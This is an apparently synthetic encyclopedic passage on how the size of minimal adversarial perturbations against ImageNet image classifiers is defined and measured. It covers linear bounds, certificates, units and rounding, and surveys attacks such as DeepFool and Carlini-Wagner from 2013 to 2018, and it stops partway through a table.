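# The size of minimal adversarial perturbations on ImageNet classifiers, 2012 to 2026

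## What a minimal adversarial perturbation is and how its size is expressed

An image classifier is a program that labels what a photograph shows. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes the classifier return a wrong label. Such changes exist for almost any photograph that a classifier labels correctly. The smallest one is the minimal adversarial perturbation, and its size measures how far the photograph is from being misclassified.

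Most of the measurements use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, from dog breeds to kitchen tools. Researchers train a network on about 1.28 million of these photographs and test it on some or all of another 50,000. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. It was about 57% for AlexNet, the 2012 network that turned the field towards deep learning, and has since reached about 90%. Studies disagree about how the minimal perturbation changed over the same years. Su and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 models and found that smaller changes fooled the more accurate ones, while a 2023 survey of 283 models found that the more accurate ones took larger changes to fool.

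### The formal definition

A network receives an image as a list x of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. At the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, with three channels, the list has 150,528 entries. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each of 1,000 categories and labels the image with the category whose logit is highest. f_k(x) denotes the logit of category k. The gradient of f_k at x is a list of the same length as x, and each entry is the rate at which the logit changes as the corresponding entry of x increases. If the gradient is long, meaning that the sum of its squared entries is large, a small change to the image can change the logit a lot.

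Let c be the true label of x, and let δ be the list of changes to the pixel values. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, define the minimal perturbation as the solution of an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f_k(x + δ) ≥ f_c(x + δ) for some k ≠ c, with every entry of x + δ in the valid pixel range.

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns the list of changes into a single size. The ImageNet literature mostly uses two norms. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Pixel values must also stay within a valid range, which is 0 to 255 in an image file and usually 0 to 1 after rescaling. A pixel that is already fully white cannot get whiter, so the perturbation must make other changes instead. The range constraint can make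 the minimal perturbation larger but never smaller.

The minimal perturbation also has an equivalent geometric description. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) defines the decision boundary as the set of points where two categories tie for the highest logit. The minimal perturbation is the shortest step from the image to the part of this boundary that surrounds the image's category, and its size is the distance to that part of the boundary.

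Papers differ on which label the perturbation must change. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines the minimal perturbation as the smallest one that changes the network's current label, whether or not that label is correct, so a misclassified image has a positive distance. If the definition uses the true label instead, a misclassified image has a distance of zero because it needs no perturbation. The choice affects averages over a whole test set, but not the distances of correctly classified images.

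### The exact distance for a linear classifier

The minimal adversarial perturbation for a linear classifier has a formula that takes a few lines to derive. No such formula is known for deep networks, but the linear one serves as an approximation.

In a linear classifier each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant: f_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k. Suppose category c leads category k by the gap g = f_c(x) − f_k(x). After a perturbation δ the gap becomes g − (w_k − w_c)·δ. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the product (w_k − w_c)·δ to at most ‖w_k − w_c‖₂ × ‖δ‖₂, and the product reaches this limit only when δ points in the same direction as w_k − w_c. To close the gap, then, δ needs an ℓ2 norm of at least

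(f_c(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖w_k − w_c‖₂,

and a step of exactly this length in the direction w_k − w_c is enough. This is the logit gap divided by the norm of the weight difference. The minimal perturbation is the smallest such value over all 999 rival categories, provided the step stays inside the valid pixel range.

The class with the nearest decision boundary is not always the one with the second-highest logit. Suppose the logit for "husky" exceeds the logit for "wolf" by 4 and the logit for "sled" by 5, and the corresponding weight differences have norms of 20 and 50. Dividing each lead by its norm gives a distance of 0.2 to "wolf" and 0.1 to "sled", so the smallest perturbation that causes an error changes the prediction to "sled", even though "wolf" had the higher logit.

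For the ℓ∞ norm, the same argument works with a different inequality. The minimal size is the gap divided by the sum of the absolute weight differences instead of their ℓ2 norm. The optimal perturbation changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the weight difference.

A network is not linear, but close to a given image a straight-line approximation describes it fairly well. Replacing each weight list by the gradient of the corresponding logit gives the first-order distance:

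(f_c(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖∇f_k(x) − ∇f_c(x)‖₂.

In many networks the only non-linear operation sets negative values to zero. Such a network is made of linear pieces, as Croce and Hein point out, and the first-order approximation is exact within each piece. If the boundary lies in another piece, where the gradients differ, the first-order distance may be too large or too small. DeepFool and several later attacks therefore take a step, recompute the gradients and step again.

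### Why accuracy does not fix the size

The formula gives the size as the margin divided by the sensitivity. The margin is the correct category's lead over a rival, and the sensitivity is how fast a well-chosen change to the image can reduce that lead. An image with a large margin may still be very close to an error if the network is sensitive enough.

A confident prediction does not imply a large distance to the decision boundary. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten makes its predicted probabilities far more extreme, but the distance stays the same because the margin and the gradients both grow tenfold. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about temperature scaling, a routine correction that divides all logits by one constant so that the predicted probabilities match the observed accuracy. Temperature scaling can correct a network's overconfidence without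 changing its robustness.

Clean accuracy depends only on whether the correct category has the highest logit on each test image, however small its lead. If a network's gradients at the test images doubled while its logits there stayed the same, its clean accuracy would not change, but every first-order distance would halve. In *ROBIC*, Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) measured up to a twofold difference in robustness among four real networks with the same architecture and similar accuracy. Better training may widen the margins, but it may also steepen the gradients, and only measurement can show which effect is larger.

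### Attacks give upper bounds, certificates give lower bounds

An attack is an algorithm that searches for a perturbation. When it finds one that causes a wrong label, the minimal perturbation can be no larger than that one, but may well be smaller. Croce and Hein note that the exact problem is NP-hard, which means that the running time of every known exact method can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. Exact solvers exist for small networks but are too slow for large ones with ordinary training. In Croce and Hein's experiments, existing attacks sometimes drastically overestimated the minimal size.

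The measured size of a minimal perturbation can differ more than eightfold depending on the attack used to find it. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) compared several attacks on one network, Inception-v3, using the same 1,000 ImageNet images and at most 100 gradient computations per image. The attack from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) produced perturbations with an average ℓ2 norm of 1.37 on the 0 to 1 scale. The average was 0.28 for a newer attack called DDN and 0.16 for the attack introduced in *Walking on the Edge*. All three changed the label of essentially every image that the network had labelled correctly. The limit on gradient computations put the Carlini-Wagner attack at a disadvantage, because it normally takes many more steps.

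A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below some size can change the label, so it gives a lower bound on the size of the minimal perturbation. Certificates usually rely on the Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance s never moves the list of logits by more than L × s. The gap between two logits can then shrink by at most √2 × L × s, which happens when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. If the logit of the correct category exceeds every other logit by at least m, the image therefore keeps its label under every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below m / (√2 L). This expression resembles the first-order distance, but it replaces the gradient at the image with an upper bound that holds for all possible images.

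That ceiling is the weak point, because computing a network's true Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. In practice the ceiling is the product of the individual layers' constants. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) warn in *LipNeXt* that this product can be very loose, which makes the certified size tiny. For example, if each of fifty layers can at most double a difference, the ceiling is 2 to the power 50, about 10¹⁵, even if differences between real images come nowhere near doubling at every layer. Hu and colleagues get useful certificates on ImageNet by designing a network whose layers cannot amplify differences at all, so it is a different kind of model from the ones in the accuracy rankings. Another method, randomised smoothing, adds noise to the image many times and takes the average prediction. Its guarantee holds only with high probability and covers the averaged classifier, not the original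 network.

Some scores estimate a lower bound on the minimal perturbation size without proving it. One is CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues proposed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). It samples gradients at random points around an image and uses them to estimate how steep the network can get nearby. Goodfellow (2018) showed in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* how this estimate can fail. In some networks, the gradients near an image carry little information about where the boundary is, a condition known as gradient masking. The estimated steepness is then too low, and the score comes out above the true minimum.

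When both a certificate and an attack are available, the true minimal size lies between the certified size and the size the attack found. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) defines the "certification gap" at a given size as the share of correctly classified images that have neither a certificate up to that size nor a proven attack within it. For ordinary ImageNet networks, generic certificates are too weak to narrow the range much, so the published sizes are in practice upper bounds. When a later paper reports a smaller size than an earlier one, the network may be more fragile, or the attack may be better.

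### Mean, median and the whole curve

An attack on a test set produces one size per image, commonly for about 1,000 images. The robustness-perturbation curve keeps all of this information. For each size ε it gives the robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still labels correctly when the attacker may use any perturbation up to ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write it as

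ρ(ε) = share of test images with d(x) > ε,

where d(x) is the smallest perturbation that the attack found for image x, and zero if the network was wrong to begin with. At ε = 0 the curve equals clean accuracy. From there it can only fall. Because d(x) is an upper bound, the measured curve lies on or above the true one.

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and one run gives the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size. A fixed-budget attack looks for any label-changing perturbation within a preset size, so it gives only one point on that curve. Scionis and colleagues list the usual budgets for ImageNet as an ℓ2 norm of 3.0 and an ℓ∞ norm of 4/255, both on the 0 to 1 scale. These budgets suit models trained to resist perturbations, but they are far too large for ordinary networks. In the experiment on Inception-v3, an ℓ2 norm of 1 was enough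 to change nearly every correct label. At a budget of 3.0, ordinary networks all have an accuracy of about zero, so the results don't show which ones are more robust.

Even among specially trained models, a ranking at a single budget can be misleading, because the curves of robust accuracy against budget can cross. Scionis and colleagues ranked ten such ImageNet models by robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ norm, and every model moved by at least two places when they varied the budget.

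The median is the size at which half of the images have changed label. A few images with very distant boundaries barely affect the median, but they do raise the mean. If misclassified images count as zero, the mean equals the area under the curve.

Counting misclassified images as zero makes the result depend on clean accuracy. Suppose that two models have accuracies of 57% and 90%, and that every correctly labelled image lies 0.2 from an error in both. The mean over the whole test set is 0.114 for the weaker model and 0.18 for the stronger one, a rise of 58% that comes entirely from accuracy. Accuracy also affects the median when distances vary between images. In the weaker model 43% of the images count as zero, so the median image is among the most fragile eighth of those that the model classifies correctly. In the stronger model the median image is close to the middle of the correctly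 classified images.

Averaging only over correctly labelled images removes this effect but introduces another. The images that a better model gets right and a weaker one gets wrong are presumably difficult, with small margins, and they count only towards the better model's average. Su and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison on the 327 of 1,000 images that all 18 models labelled correctly. This compares the models on the same images, but the set leans towards easy photographs.

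Failed attacks also make a mean perturbation size hard to interpret unless the success rate is given with it. Zhang and colleagues average only over successful attacks, which is reasonable because a failed attack has no size to report. In one of their tests, on a specially trained network for handwritten digits, the DDN attack with 20 gradient computations succeeded on 43% of the images, with a mean size of 1.61. With 100 gradient computations, it succeeded on all of them, and the mean rose to 2.12. The longer search was the stronger attack, but its mean was higher because it included the hard images on which the shorter search had failed.

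### Untargeted and targeted distances

The definition above is untargeted, meaning any wrong label counts. A targeted attack must produce one chosen label, such as "teapot". Each of the 999 wrong labels has its own targeted distance, and the untargeted distance is the smallest of these. The same rule applies to certificates. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) finds a certified size for each target and takes the minimum as the untargeted certified size.

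A targeted distance is never smaller than the untargeted distance for the same image, and for a randomly chosen target it is usually larger, since most categories are unrelated to the image. The comparisons of CLEVER with attacks on ImageNet networks include random targets, and the sizes for those targets are not directly comparable with untargeted results. Aiming at particular labels can also be a way to search for untargeted perturbations. Scionis and colleagues direct some runs at each of the nine most likely wrong labels but accept any misclassification, so the result still counts as untargeted.

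### Units and input resolution

The same perturbation can be reported as 0.1, 0.15 or 39, depending on the unit. RMS distortion, the easiest of these units to picture, is the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, measured in grey levels on the 0 to 255 scale. If every pixel value changes by one grey level, the RMS distortion is 1.

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. An RMS distortion of 1 grey level is therefore an ℓ2 norm of about 388 on the 0 to 255 scale, or 1.52 on the 0 to 1 scale. An RMS distortion of 0.1 grey levels is an ℓ2 norm of 38.8 on the first scale and 0.152 on the second.

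| Input size (pixels) | Pixel values | ℓ2 norm at RMS 1, 0 to 255 scale | ℓ2 norm at RMS 1, 0 to 1 scale | Largest ℓ2 norm within ℓ∞ 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 388 | 1.52 | 6.1 |
| 299 × 299 | 268,203 | 518 | 2.03 | 8.1 |
| 336 × 336 | 338,688 | 582 | 2.28 | 9.1 |

The last column shows how the two norms relate. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets every value change by up to four levels. If they all change by four, the ℓ2 norm at 224 × 224 pixels is about 6.1, twice the customary ℓ2 budget of 3.0. This is the maximum, and most perturbations within the ℓ∞ budget have a smaller ℓ2 norm. The ℓ2 norm constrains the ℓ∞ norm even less tightly. An ℓ2 norm of 0.152 could come from a change of a tenth of a level at every value or of 39 levels at a single value.

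The ℓ2 norm depends on resolution because it grows with the number of values. At equal RMS distortion, a 336-pixel input gives an ℓ2 norm 1.5 times that of a 224-pixel input. Enlarging a photograph together with its perturbation raises the ℓ2 norm, though the picture looks the same. Later models often take larger inputs than earlier ones, so the ℓ2 norms of minimal perturbations can grow over the years even if their RMS distortion does not.

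The measured size of a perturbation also depends on the scale of the input. Maho and colleagues point out that most models take values from 0 to 1, while others take −1 to 1 or −3 to 3, which makes the ℓ2 norm two or six times as large for the same change to the image. They recommend measuring on the original pixel values. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead divide the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation by that of the image, so the result depends on how bright the image is.

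### Rounding to whole grey levels

Image files usually store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Most attacks work with real numbers and can change a value by 0.05, which these files can't store. In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) reviewed 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two 2019 computer vision conferences and found that the attacks in 88% of them produced arrays of real numbers instead of images.

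Rounding hardly changes the size of large perturbations. It adds an error of about 0.29 levels RMS, which raises an RMS distortion of 1 to about 1.04. Small perturbations shrink instead, because a change of less than half a level rounds to zero. Bonnet and colleagues modelled the perturbation as a random direction and found that rounding shrinks it whenever its RMS distortion is below about 0.28 levels.

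Rounding removes almost all of a perturbation of a tenth of a level. Under the same model, the changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and only changes larger than 0.5, or five standard deviations, survive rounding. That happens about once in 1.7 million values. A 224-pixel image has 150,528 values, so rounding would restore more than nine in ten images exactly, with the correct label. Real perturbations are less even than random ones and may keep some of their larger changes, but in the experiments rounding still ruined the standard attacks on ordinary networks.

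A perturbation made of whole levels can still have an RMS distortion as small as 0.1 if one value in a hundred, about 1,500 in all, moves by a single level and the rest stay the same. The difficulty is choosing which values to move. Bonnet and colleagues let each value round either up or down, and use the gradient to find the choices that push most strongly towards the wrong label relative to the distortion they add. For a photograph of a street sign, ordinary rounding left a distortion of 0.23 levels and the correct label, while their method raised the distortion to 0.32 levels and changed the label to "doormat".

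Zhang and colleagues measured how much requiring whole-number pixel values increases perturbation size on Inception-v3, which takes 299-pixel inputs. Without rounding, their attack needed an average ℓ2 norm of 0.16, or 0.08 levels RMS. With rounding after every step, and steps adjusted to allow for it, the average was 0.28, or 0.14 levels. Rounding only once, at the end, raised it to 1.43, or 0.70 levels. Whole numbers are also real numbers, so the real-valued minimum can't exceed the whole-number minimum. For perturbations this small, the difference between the two conventions is as large as many of the differences between models.

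## 2013 to 2017: the first measurements, from AlexNet to Inception

The first ImageNet measurement covered one network and 64 images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made AlexNet mislabel photographs by changing the pixels so little that each altered picture looked the same as the original. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. The average RMS distortion over the 64 examples was 0.0065 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 1.7 grey levels.

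Their method starts with a wrong label t, chosen in advance, and looks for a small perturbation that produces it. A hard requirement on the label is difficult to optimise, so they replaced it with a penalty and minimised

c × ‖δ‖₂² + loss(x + δ, t), with every entry of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to t, so it falls as the network becomes more confident in t. The constant c sets how heavily the perturbation's size is penalized. If c is too high, the perturbation stays near zero and the label doesn't change. If c is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues therefore solved the problem repeatedly with different values of c and kept the smallest perturbation that changed the label. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization algorithm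 that estimates curvature from recent gradients and keeps each pixel in its valid range.

The figure of 1.7 levels is well above AlexNet's untargeted minimum. It is probably a targeted distance, because the AlexNet examples pictured in the paper were all misclassified as "ostrich". A result for one network also can't establish a trend. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) repeated the method on VGG-16, a more accurate network from 2014, and found a mean distortion of 0.0107, or 2.7 levels, over 112 examples. The two runs used different code and different photographs, so the difference in distortion may not come from the networks. On a small network for handwritten digits, the same replication found a distortion of 0.089, about eight times that for VGG-16.

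### The fast gradient sign method, 2014

L-BFGS was slow, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single gradient computation. Let J(x, y) be the training loss for image x with true label y. The fast gradient sign method sets

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

Every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss, as in the optimal ℓ∞ perturbation for a linear classifier.

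The method came from Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. In a weighted sum of n pixel values whose weights have an average absolute size of m, moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. This change grows with n, though no value moves by more than ε. If the values move in random directions instead, the changes mostly cancel. For 150,528 values of equal weight, the aligned perturbation has about 388 times the typical effect of a random one. In their ImageNet demonstration, a step of about one grey level per value changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph.

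The method was designed for speed, and it gives a poor estimate of the minimum. It computes the direction only once, at the original image, and it changes unimportant pixels as much as important ones, which makes the ℓ2 norm larger than necessary.

### DeepFool, 2015

Later surveys mostly estimate the minimum in one of three ways, and DeepFool is the oldest of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the exact solution for a linear classifier and applied it repeatedly:

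1. At the current point, compute the logits and their gradients, and treat the network as linear.
2. For each rival category, divide the current label's lead by the norm of the gradient difference. This estimates the distance to that rival's boundary.
3. Step straight to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. If the label has not changed, go back to the first step from the new point.
5. When it has changed, add up the steps and lengthen the total by 2%, so that the image ends up across the boundary and not on it.

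A toy image with two pixel values, each between 0 and 10, is enough to run this by hand. Let the image be (5, 5), and let three categories have the logits

f_A = 4x₁ + 3x₂
f_B = x₁ − x₂ + 20
f_C = 4x₁ + x₂ + 2.

The logits at (5, 5) are 35, 20 and 27, so the label is A.

| Rival | Lead of A | Weight difference (rival minus A) | Norm | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 15 | (−3, −4) | 5 | 3 |
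| C | 8 | (0, −2) | 2 | 4 |

C has the second-highest logit, but the boundary with B is nearer. The step to that boundary is A's lead over B, divided by the squared norm of the difference between their weights, times that difference, or 15/25 × (−3, −4) = (−1.8, −2.4). It ends at (3.2, 2.6), where A and B tie at 20.6 and C has 17.4. Lengthening the step by 2% gives (3.164, 2.552), where B leads A by 20.61 to 20.31. The reported perturbation size is therefore 3.06, while the true minimum is 3.

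This classifier is linear, so one step is enough. On a curved boundary, the stopping rule can make the perturbation too large. Suppose A's lead over B is 9 − p², where p is a single pixel value that starts at 1. The boundary is at p = 3, a distance of 2. At the start, the lead is 8 and falls at a rate of 2 per unit, so the linear estimate of the distance is 4. DeepFool moves to p = 5, finds a new label and stops, with a perturbation twice as large as necessary. When the estimate is too short, the label stays the same and the algorithm takes another step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that their method is greedy and is not guaranteed to reach the minimum, though they believed it came close.

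*DeepFool* tested two networks on the ImageNet validation images. CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, had 57.4% accuracy, and GoogLeNet had 68.7%. The average perturbation, as a fraction of the image's ℓ2 norm, was 0.0027 for CaffeNet and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet. These fractions can be converted to grey levels using the norm of a typical image, which *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) gives as about 50,000 on the 0 to 255 scale. That is an RMS pixel value of about 129, so the RMS perturbations are roughly 0.35 grey levels for CaffeNet and 0.25 for GoogLeNet. The conversion is rough because it treats all images as equally bright.

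The fast gradient sign method gave much larger ratios than DeepFool, 0.035 for CaffeNet and 0.047 for GoogLeNet, or about 4.5 and 6.1 levels. GoogLeNet, the more accurate network, was more robust than CaffeNet by this measure but less robust by DeepFool's.

Part of the reversal may come from how the team chose ε. DeepFool's figure is an average of individual distances, but for the fast gradient sign method they used the smallest single ε that left 90% of the images misclassified, which reflects the images hardest to fool rather than typical ones. If the 90% included images the network already misclassified without any perturbation, CaffeNet started 11 percentage points closer to that threshold.

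### Iterated gradients and the search over budgets, 2016

An obvious improvement to the fast gradient sign method is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method. It starts from the original image and limits the change to each pixel value to ε. Each round moves every pixel value by one grey level in the direction that raises the loss, then clips any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the range from 0 to 255. The number of rounds was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, so an ε of 4 levels got 5 rounds and an ε of 16 got 20. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) treats the method as equivalent to projected gradient descent under the ℓ∞ norm, and most later work uses that name.

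Kurakin and colleagues ran both the single-step and iterated versions on Inception-v3 with all 50,000 validation images. A single step roughly halved top-1 accuracy at the smallest budget, 2 levels. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to 32 levels and approached zero only at 128, where people could no longer recognise the pictures either. Evidently, taking a larger step in a fixed direction could not replace finding a better direction. The iterated version caused more misclassifications at every budget below 48 levels.

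A binary search over ε turns this fixed-budget attack into an estimate of the minimum:

1. Start with a lower limit of zero and an upper limit at which the attack succeeds.
2. Run the whole attack with a budget halfway between the two.
3. If it succeeds, lower the upper limit to that budget. If it fails, raise the lower limit to it.
4. Repeat until the limits are close together, and report the upper one.

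The same procedure works under the ℓ2 norm if each step follows the gradient itself and the attack scales the perturbation back whenever its ℓ2 norm exceeds the budget. In the toy example, the true distance is 3. With starting limits of 0 and 10, the search tries budgets of 5 (success), 2.5 (failure), 3.75 (success), 3.125 (success) and 2.8125 (failure). These five runs narrow the distance to between 2.8125 and 3.125, and each further run halves the interval.

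On a real network, only the upper limit is trustworthy, because it comes with an actual perturbation. A failed run may mean that no perturbation of that size exists or that the attack missed one, and a single miss sends the rest of the search towards larger budgets. For ordinary ImageNet networks, whose minimal perturbations are often below one grey level, the step size also has to shrink with the budget. If each step is one level and the budget is half a level, the first step uses the whole budget and later steps can only move values from one end of the allowed range to the other.

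### The Carlini-Wagner attack, 2016

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty formulation of 2013 and rebuilt most of its parts. For a target label t, their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c × max(max_{i≠t} f_i(x + δ) − f_t(x + δ), 0).

The penalty is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the target's logit. It is zero once the target's logit is at least as high as every other, so raising that logit further doesn't improve the attack's objective. The weight c now multiplies the penalty instead of the distortion.

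In the toy example with target B, moving a distance s straight towards B's boundary leaves a gap of 15 − 5s, so the attack minimises s² + c(15 − 5s) for s up to 3. With c = 1, the minimum is at s = 2.5, where the label is still A. With c = 1.2, it is at s = 3, exactly on the boundary, and it stays there for larger values of c.

In a real network, if the weight c is too large, the first steps of the search close the gap but do little to limit distortion, and the search ends with a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner therefore used binary search to find the smallest c that succeeds. On handwritten digits, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the smallest they could get with any c for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%.

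They tested seven penalties, and the worst produced perturbations about three times as large as the best. The worst was cross-entropy, the loss that Szegedy and colleagues had used. A confident network gives the target class a probability close to zero, and small changes to the image barely affect that probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy penalty was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image but about one half at the nearest adversarial example. A weight large enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too large by the end. Logits change almost linearly between the original image and the adversarial example, so one weight can work for the whole search.

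The attack keeps the altered image's pixel values between 0 and 1 by writing each as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w. It uses Adam, a variant of gradient descent, and starts from several random points near the image to avoid poor local minima. Carlini and Wagner then rounded the result to whole grey levels. If rounding made the attack fail, they changed one pixel value at a time until it worked again.

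On ImageNet they attacked Inception-v3 with 1,000 photographs that it had labelled correctly.

| Attack and goal | Mean ℓ2 norm (0 to 1 scale) | RMS distortion in grey levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Carlini-Wagner, random target | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Carlini-Wagner, least likely target | 2.22 | 1.09 |
| DeepFool, untargeted | 0.91 | 0.45 |

The choice of target changed the size of the perturbation sevenfold on a single network. The untargeted figure may be somewhat high, because Carlini and Wagner describe approximating the easiest target by trying 100 of the 999 wrong labels at random, which will often miss the nearest one. The long search also mattered, since the average perturbation was about four times larger when Zhang and colleagues shortened the search.

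Under the ℓ∞ norm, the new attack, the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version all produced untargeted perturbations averaging 0.004, or one grey level. These figures are too coarsely rounded to show any difference between the attacks. The attacks did differ when the target label was chosen at random. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step, then reached the target label for only 2% of images.

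### Did newer networks need smaller perturbations?

DeepFool's two ImageNet figures suggested that more accurate networks were easier to fool, since GoogLeNet was newer and more accurate than CaffeNet but took a perturbation about 30% smaller. But in a larger comparison, *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) found that perturbations generally grew with accuracy. They tested eight networks, from AlexNet, with 57% accuracy, to ResNet-152, with 75%, on 10,000 photographs that every network labelled correctly, ten from each category. For one photograph of a tiger shark, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm on the 0 to 255 scale rose from 16 for VGG-16 to 61 for GoogLeNet, 111 for ResNet-50 and 166 for ResNet-152. Rozsa and colleagues concluded that better networks separate the categories more widely, which makes them both more accurate and more robust.

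Their attacks make that conclusion doubtful. All three computed one direction at the original image and moved along it until the label changed. One used the sign of the gradient, one the gradient itself, and one a direction that lowers the correct category's score while raising that of the closest rival. If the gradients of deeper networks change faster as the image is perturbed, a fixed direction leads less directly to a label change, and the measured perturbation grows even if the true minimum doesn't. The fast gradient sign column in the DeepFool paper had shown the same pattern. The photographs also came from the training set, and a network that has fitted its training images more closely may have wider margins on them than on new ones.

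Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, compared four attacks on VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, whose accuracies range from about 68% to 78%. One was their own Boundary Attack, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label. It starts from random noise that the network labels differently from the original image. It then moves along the decision boundary in small random steps, keeping those that bring the picture closer to the original while the network still mislabels it. They reported the median squared change per pixel value over 250 images. The table gives the square root in grey levels, assuming their figures are on a 0 to 1 scale, because they would be implausibly small on a 0 to 255 scale.

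| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One gradient direction | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| DeepFool | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The attack with a fixed direction found almost no difference between the networks. The three attacks that adjust their direction all found smaller perturbations for the newer networks. This agrees with DeepFool's original result and suggests that Rozsa and colleagues' measurements reflected the weakness of their attacks on deeper networks at least as much as the robustness of those networks.

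The ordering of the three networks depends partly on the unit, because their input sizes differ. VGG-19 and ResNet-50 usually take images 224 pixels on a side, and Inception-v3 takes 299. As ℓ2 norms on the 0 to 1 scale, the DeepFool medians are 0.17 for VGG-19, 0.11 for ResNet-50 and 0.12 for Inception-v3, so ResNet-50 replaces Inception-v3 as the most fragile. The Boundary Attack gives the same reversal.

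Differences between laboratories were larger still. Carlini and Wagner measured DeepFool's distance for Inception-v3 as 0.45 levels, nearly eight times the 0.06 that Brendel and colleagues measured. Some of the gap arises because the first figure is a mean and the second a median, and the two groups also ran different implementations. Carlini and Wagner found that their own attack produced perturbations about a third as large as DeepFool's, while Brendel and colleagues, who ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with its default settings, found that DeepFool's were smaller on all three networks. Comparing networks using figures from different papers could therefore have suggested a misleading trend. None of these papers could show how close its attack came to the true minimum, and later minimum-norm attacks found smaller perturbations.

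A later run of DeepFool shows how widely distances to the decision boundary vary within one network. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues, 2023) applied it to AlexNet and VGG-19 with 16,500 photographs, 20 from each of 825 categories. The average perturbation was about a thousandth of the image's norm for both networks, or roughly a tenth of a grey level. The smallest were about 10⁻⁸ for AlexNet and 10⁻⁷ for VGG-19, so those photographs were already practically on a boundary. Random perturbations of the same sizes had far less effect. DeepFool's perturbations changed AlexNet's logits by about 100 times the size of the input change on average, and random ones by less than 2 times.

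Distances were also consistently smaller for some categories than for others, although Maheshwari and colleagues note that photographs of one category also tend to share colours, and therefore norms, which affects the ratio. Twenty photographs of one category are thus weaker evidence about a network than twenty from different categories. Averages rounded to the nearest power of ten are also too coarse to rank the two networks, because the original figures, 0.0027 for CaffeNet and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, would both round to 0.001.

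More photographs would have made each network's average more precise, but three networks would still have been too few. Three networks fall into order of decreasing robustness by chance one time in six. GoogLeNet differs from CaffeNet in depth, layer design and training as well as accuracy, and comparing only these two networks can't show which difference caused the gap in robustness. Maho and colleagues found differences of up to twofold within a single architecture, which is more than the 1.4-fold gap between CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. Separating the effect of accuracy from everything else required testing many more networks with the same set of attacks, and *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* tested 18 in 2018.

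## 2018: eighteen models and the finding that accuracy costs robustness

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* covers 18 networks from seven architecture families. The least accurate was a small MobileNet, designed for phones, and the most accurate was NASNet, whose layout came from an automated search. The input sizes below are from *Adversarial Survey*, the code Su and colleagues released with the paper.

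| Family | Models | Clean accuracy | Input size (pixels) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet (2012) | AlexNet | 56.9% | 227 |
| VGG (2014) | 16, 19 | 71.5%, 71.1% | 224 |
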